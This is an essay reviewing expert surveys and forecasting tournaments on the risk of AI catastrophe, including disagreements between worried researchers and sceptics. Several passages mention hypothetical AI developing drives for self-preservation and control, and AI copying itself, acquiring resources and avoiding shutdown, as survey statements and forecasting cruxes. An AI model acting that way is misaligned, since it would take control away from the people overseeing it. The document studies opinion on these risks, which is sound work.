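Many AI researchers raise the same objections to the case for AI catastrophe as the public does. They already know that engineers train AI systems instead of writing their rules, which should make the case shorter for them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. Of these, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

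About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and about a tenth replied. Those who replied were probably more interested in the subject than those who didn't.

### Knowing the terms and worrying

Many of these experts hardly knew the vocabulary of AI safety. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the full results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

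However, people can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so at least one in seven accepted something like instrumental convergence while hardly knowing the term. Experts also have gaps in their own field, as 43% were unfamiliar or barely familiar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard term in machine learning theory.

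Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. AGI here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
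| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Among the objections that gave a reason, the most common was that AGI is too far away. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. The survey predates the mathematical proofs of 2026, so both the objection and the doubt about existing methods are probably harder to defend now.

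In Field's survey, safety researchers and academics barely differed on whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but they were far apart on whether people could turn it off. This comparison is shaky because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them. Similarly, the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report went along with his first three premises but disagreed with him about what would happen next.

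Respondents who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity associated with only about 5% of the variation in that view.

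Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with its premises. But familiarity with AI safety research and worry about AI would also be correlated if worried people read more about the subject. The correlation could even come largely from safety researchers, who need to know the field's terms for their work and presumably chose that work because they were worried.

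Field also ran a better test of cause and effect by giving each participant one of four short texts, chosen at random. One was by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who gave the cancer example, and another was the engineer Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies. The third was part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of rapid AI progress. The fourth, a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

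Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts about catastrophe were not clearly more effective than the WIRED article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading is also very different from knowing a field. Still, the result suggests that no short text had a quick and powerful effect on experts who were new to the argument.

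Some of the written complaints help explain why, since clearer writing wouldn't resolve them. One participant wrote of the reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to forecasting AI by extending a line on a graph.

### What researchers like to read

In an older pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed a selection of introductions to AI safety to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published at major machine learning conferences in 2021. The researchers preferred technical texts by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones. They liked Jacob Steinhardt's "More is Different for AI" best and Carlsmith's "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" least, with a piece by Ajeya Cotra second to last.

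Steinhardt may have ranked first because he claimed so little. A commenter on the study pointed out that he barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, and guessed that a typical researcher would read his posts and carry on as before. Carlsmith, who finished last, sets out the whole argument. The ranking therefore can't show whether Steinhardt did better because he explained his argument well or because his conclusion was easier to accept. The same problem arises when comparing the three short blog posts with Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

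Cotra's piece uses the analogy of a child who inherits a company, which seemed to work well on the public in Wilson's pilot study. If both small studies are right, an analogy that shortens the case for the public may irritate the people who know the most about the technology.

### The same experts on AI and nuclear war

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the chances of several kinds of disaster and tried to persuade each other. A disaster counted as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of all people within five years. The experts in the table are specialists in the danger concerned, except in the rows for any cause.

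| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |

The superforecasters estimated a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, but only seven specialists in biological risks completed the final survey on it, too few for a useful ratio between the two groups' estimates.

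Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while AI specialists gave a higher figure for AI than nuclear specialists gave for nuclear war. Both groups of specialists gave higher estimates for their own subject than superforecasters did, perhaps because people who worry about a danger are more likely to study it. That would not explain why the ratio of specialists' estimates to superforecasters' was nearly three times as large for AI as for nuclear war. The difference could be due to missing evidence, since forecasters can start from the same warheads and false alarms when they consider nuclear war but have no similar starting point for AI.

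Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of argument, neither side had materially changed the other's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed and were forecasting events too distant for any result to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

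By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and superforecasters 2.3%.

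The experts were therefore less wrong about the speed of AI, but this only weakly supports their views on catastrophe. The four measures are closely related, so they count for less than four independent tests would. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who forecast well were about as worried about the long-term risks as people who forecast badly. Being right about when a machine will win a mathematics medal also doesn't make someone right about whether AI will take over.

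### Eighty hours of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never fully understood the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander thought that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, probably wasn't enough. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with AI as the only subject.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI and knew the field well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The participants argued on a private forum, questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

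The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. At the start the worried median was 250 times the sceptical one, and at the end it was still about 170 times as large. (The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a permanent loss of control that left people alive and prosperous didn't qualify.)

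Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six worried people lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of "a public statement by most of the leading figures", apparently the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction. The warning was reassuring to someone who already accepted the argument, because it showed that powerful people were paying attention.

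The two sides understood each other fairly well. In a survey afterwards, the worried participants and the sceptics each described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. The first argument on the sceptics' list was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and the worried participants replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive.

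### What would change their minds

The participants also looked for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and everyone made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each crux $C$, they estimated how likely it was and how it would change their estimate of a catastrophe, $U$. These numbers have to fit together:

$$P(U)=P(C)\,P(U\mid C)+P(\text{not }C)\,P(U\mid\text{not }C)$$

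One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance. If it happened, the sceptic's estimate of a catastrophe would rise to 1%, and if it didn't, the estimate would stay at about 0.1%:

$$0.01\times 0.01+0.99\times 0.001\approx 0.0011$$

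Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. The average is small partly because the sceptics thought a positive answer very unlikely. Their low estimates of the risk guarantee something like this, because a person whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one in ten chance of ever raising it to 1%.

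If METR did reach that conclusion, the median sceptic's estimate would rise about tenfold, but only to 1%, while the worried participant's would be about 25%. The break-ins of 2026 didn't settle the question, because no AI agent is known to have kept itself running outside its owners' control. Either way, the sceptics would still object that killing everyone is very hard. They gave AI only a 1% chance of killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, compared with the worried group's 32%, so they doubted the earlier steps too.

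Some evidence that seems relevant would have barely changed participants' estimates. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence, in different kinds of AI system, would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who judged them. AI solving new mathematical problems would have raised the sceptics' median only from 0.10% to 0.12% and slightly reassured the worried group, so if participants predicted their own reactions correctly, the AI proofs of 2026 changed few minds.

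Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change. Superforecasters wanted to know whether other superforecasters had changed their minds. This may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes sides has probably learned something, but a list of famous signatories therefore shortens the argument only for people who already trust them.

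### Whether a better explanation would have helped

The study is evidence against the view that the case for AI catastrophe is merely badly explained. These sceptics had time, a financial incentive to engage, and opponents who could answer their questions. They could summarise the argument afterwards, which rules out the simplest kind of misunderstanding, although Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone can summarise an argument without fully appreciating its strength.

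The sceptics weren't typical experts, because the institute picked them from people who had taken part in the tournament and still gave AI extinction a chance below 1%. That selection probably excluded anyone whom a good explanation could easily persuade. Many of Field's respondents had barely heard of instrumental convergence, and a clear account of it might still change some of their minds. At the Harvard event, newcomers also changed their views more than people who had already heard a great deal about the subject.

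Experts in other fields can be stubborn too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint projects. About 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and the rest said it was complicated. Those projects usually end with an experiment that both sides helped design, whereas the AI forecasters had to wait until 2030 for most of their answers.

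The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* identifies a deeper difference in how participants treated theoretical arguments with several logical steps. Worried participants were willing to rely on them, while sceptics doubted that they were much use for predicting anything. Writing such an argument more clearly would therefore not give these sceptics a reason to accept it.

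The two groups' views were closer than their headline forecasts. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI at 30%, against the worried group's 40%. But the groups differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. An advocate could therefore spend an hour persuading such a sceptic that machines can surpass people, which the sceptic already believes.

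### Larger surveys

In the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about the risk without first presenting an argument. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they worded the question about extinction or something similarly bad in four ways. The median answer was 5% for three of the versions and 10% for the other.

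Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part, later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He too was asking for a mechanism. The 5% is still meaningful without one, but two researchers who both gave that answer may have had completely different disasters in mind.

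Wording can have a huge effect on such small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) *LEAP survey*, a critical forum post, cites an earlier survey by the institute in which different wording changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of about 750,000. A median of 5% is better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how likely they think it is.

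The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts every month or two. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar reward. AI did so in 2026. As in the tournament, the experts had underestimated how fast AI would progress.

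In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

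The expected speed of progress changed these experts' estimates by a factor of five. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether early accidents would frighten governments into acting before a disaster became that large, which is much the same as the dispute over Carlsmith's fifth premise. The survey closed a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't show whether a real accident changed anyone's view.

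The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore take AI's risks seriously, but they disagree with the worried experts about how likely it is to end humanity, just as scientists who agree that nuclear war would be terrible disagree about whether it would kill everyone.

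### Briefing legislators

Legislators are rarely AI experts and have less time than forecasters. ControlAI, the campaign group that sponsored the SciShow episode, reports that it briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 and that very few of them were up to date on AI or its risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

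The support ControlAI won from politicians is a real political result, and it suggests that a short meeting can be enough to win a politician's public backing. But it is weak evidence that the meetings changed what anyone believed. ControlAI wrote the account of the meetings and is campaigning for rules on AI. Politicians who agree to a meeting about AI may already be worried about it, and some may have signed because of their constituents, their party or the news. Supporting a campaign statement also carries much less political risk than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. And a politician could sign because they worry about misuse, or because famous scientists are worried, without accepting that an AI system would seek power.

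A briefing also has to convey uncertainty to someone who may remember only one number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends giving two. It describes a six-sided die on which one side is known to have a star and as many as four sides could have one. The evidence supports a 1/6 chance of rolling a star, but the chance could be as high as 4/6. For AI, the first number would reflect what people have already observed and the second what they can't yet rule out. A legislator could then see how much of the warning depends on missing evidence, though the briefer would have to spend part of the meeting explaining why there are two numbers.

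A campaign group could test its briefings quite cheaply. It could ask every legislator who accepts a meeting the same few questions, brief a randomly chosen half of them, and ask everyone again before briefing the rest. If the questions covered the premises as well as the policy, the answers would show whether the legislators had taken in the argument or only agreed to support the campaign.
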